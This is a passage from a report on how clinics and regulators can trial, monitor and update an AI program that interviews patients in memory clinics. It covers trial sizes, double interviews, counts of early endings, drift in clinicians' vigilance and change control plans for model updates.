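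A hospital must also decide whether silent running is research, which needs ethical approval, or a check on its own service. The HRA (2026) told the National Commission that organisations need greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Asking for explicit consent seems right in either case, because patients give up most of an hour for an interview that will not help them.

During **supervised use**, the clinician reads the record but still asks about every critical symptom. A second person follows up urgent disclosures on the day of the interview. The clinic counts how often patients change an answer when the clinician repeats a question, and how often the record leads the clinician to ask something they would otherwise have missed. It should set limits in advance, such as suspending the program if one suicide risk is missed or if more than one interview in ten ends early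 without the patient asking to stop.

The Commission's proposal would give this stage a legal form. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to a learner driver's L-plates. The regulator would let hospitals use a new model under close supervision, and grant fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. Memory clinics would benefit from having evidence from real patients before the model was widely used. However, a provisional permission could become permanent through habit unless it expires when the maker fails to produce the evidence.

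A randomised trial should measure whether patients receive the correct diagnosis, how long they wait, whether staff miss urgent cases and how much clinician time each patient takes. To judge the diagnosis, a panel of specialists could review each case after a year, using scans and follow-up, without knowing whether the program was used. Clinician time should include reading records, repeating questions and answering alerts, which timing only the appointment would miss. Randomising whole clinics would be better than randomising individual patients, because a specialist who has learned the program's 21 core questions may start asking them of all patients, including those in the control group.

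Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose usual care gives the correct diagnosis to 80% of patients and the program raises that to 85%. A trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Randomising clinics instead of patients would raise the number further, since patients within a clinic resemble one another.

Even 1,800 patients would be too few to compare missed emergencies. If one interview in 100 contained an emergency, there would be about nine in each group, and the difference between missing one and missing two could easily be due to chance. Researchers could measure common errors and average delays before release, but they could measure the rare and most serious failures only once many clinics were using the program and pooling their results.

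### Monitoring after release

Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on collecting safety data after sale, and they must report serious incidents to the MHRA. Hospitals and patients can report problems through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme, which the National Commission wants to improve. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

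Incident reports work best for failures that somebody notices. A record filed under the wrong patient or an interview that frightens someone will probably be reported, but a false denial of hallucinations will not, because the clinician has no reason to suspect it. If the patient reacts badly to an antipsychotic a year later, the ward may report the drug reaction without connecting it to the interview. A low number of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that an AI interviewer is finding the symptoms it should.

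Double interviews can find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The clinic picks patients at random, and a clinician takes a full history before opening the program's record. Someone then compares the two. One clinic could manage perhaps 100 of these a year, which would be enough to detect a large fall in overall sensitivity but too few to measure sensitivity precisely for a symptom that affects one patient in ten. The sample would include about ten patients with that symptom, and if the program found eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 49% to 94%. If ten clinics pooled their samples and the program found 80 of 100 cases, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

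Patients should be chosen at random for a second interview. If clinicians choose them, they will pick those whose records look odd, and a false "no" in a tidy record will go unnoticed again. The sample should also include people who live alone, since there may be nobody else to contradict their answers.

Early endings are easier to track because the software can count them automatically. If 10% of a service's 200 monthly interviews normally end early, the monthly count will vary around 20. A count of 33 or more would be so unlikely by chance that staff should look for a cause, such as a slow server or a new version that mistakes pauses for the end of the interview. The clinic should separately count interviews ended by the patient, the staff and the program, because a faster server will not help if more patients are stopping because the questions upset them.

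An overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 5% of 900 interviews with native English speakers and 25% of 100 interviews with other patients end early, the overall rate is only 7%. Clinics should therefore report results by language, hearing, education, severity of impairment and whether an informant took part. In a small service, some of these groups will contain too few people for a reliable rate, which is another reason to pool data. Staff can also review every failed interview in a small group, since there will not be many.

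Clinicians need monitoring too. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a scheme for testing AI devices with the regulator, warns that people may check a system's output less carefully as they get used to it being right. It therefore advises against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard. A memory clinic could measure this change by counting how often specialists still repeat the few critical questions. If they did so for 95% of patients in the first month and 40% a year later, the clinic would have lost much of its protection against false denials without any change to the software.

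The software will also change. The Emory agent's 83.5% sensitivity was measured with a particular combination of Claude 3.5, scripts, speech recogniser and waiting time. Replacing any of them could alter the result, and a newer model that is better in general might still combine two questions or accept an early "no" more often. The maker may not be responsible for the change if another company supplies the model. The joint NHS England and MHRA letter advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage risks at each model update.

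In the United States, monitoring may have to extend to the underlying model that a device maker has built on, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. In its discussion paper, the FDA also considers evaluating the finished product as patients will use it, rather than the language model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. That approach would suit an AI interviewer, since many of its problems arise where the model, the speech software and the script connect.

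Having to repeat the entire approval process for every small update would discourage makers from fixing known faults. One alternative is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker and regulator agree in advance which changes are allowed and which tests each must pass. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) recommends clear guidance on such plans for AI devices, but the guidance is not yet in place.

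For an AI interviewer, the plan would need different tests for different parts. A maker can test a new speech recogniser on old recordings and a new summariser on old transcripts, because the correct output is already known. It cannot test a new interviewer this way, because once the program words a question differently, the patient's recorded answer is no longer a reply to that question. Simulated patients can partly replace the recordings. For example, if the new version asks about hallucinations in all 300 simulated interviews, the maker can be 95% confident that it would skip the question less than 1% of the time under those conditions.

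After a change to the model or the questions, the clinic needs interviews with real patients to check whether they still understand what they are asked. For a few weeks, it could return to repeating every critical question and double-interview more patients than usual. It should also print the software version on each record so that, if a fault is found later, staff can identify the patients interviewed with that version and ask them again.
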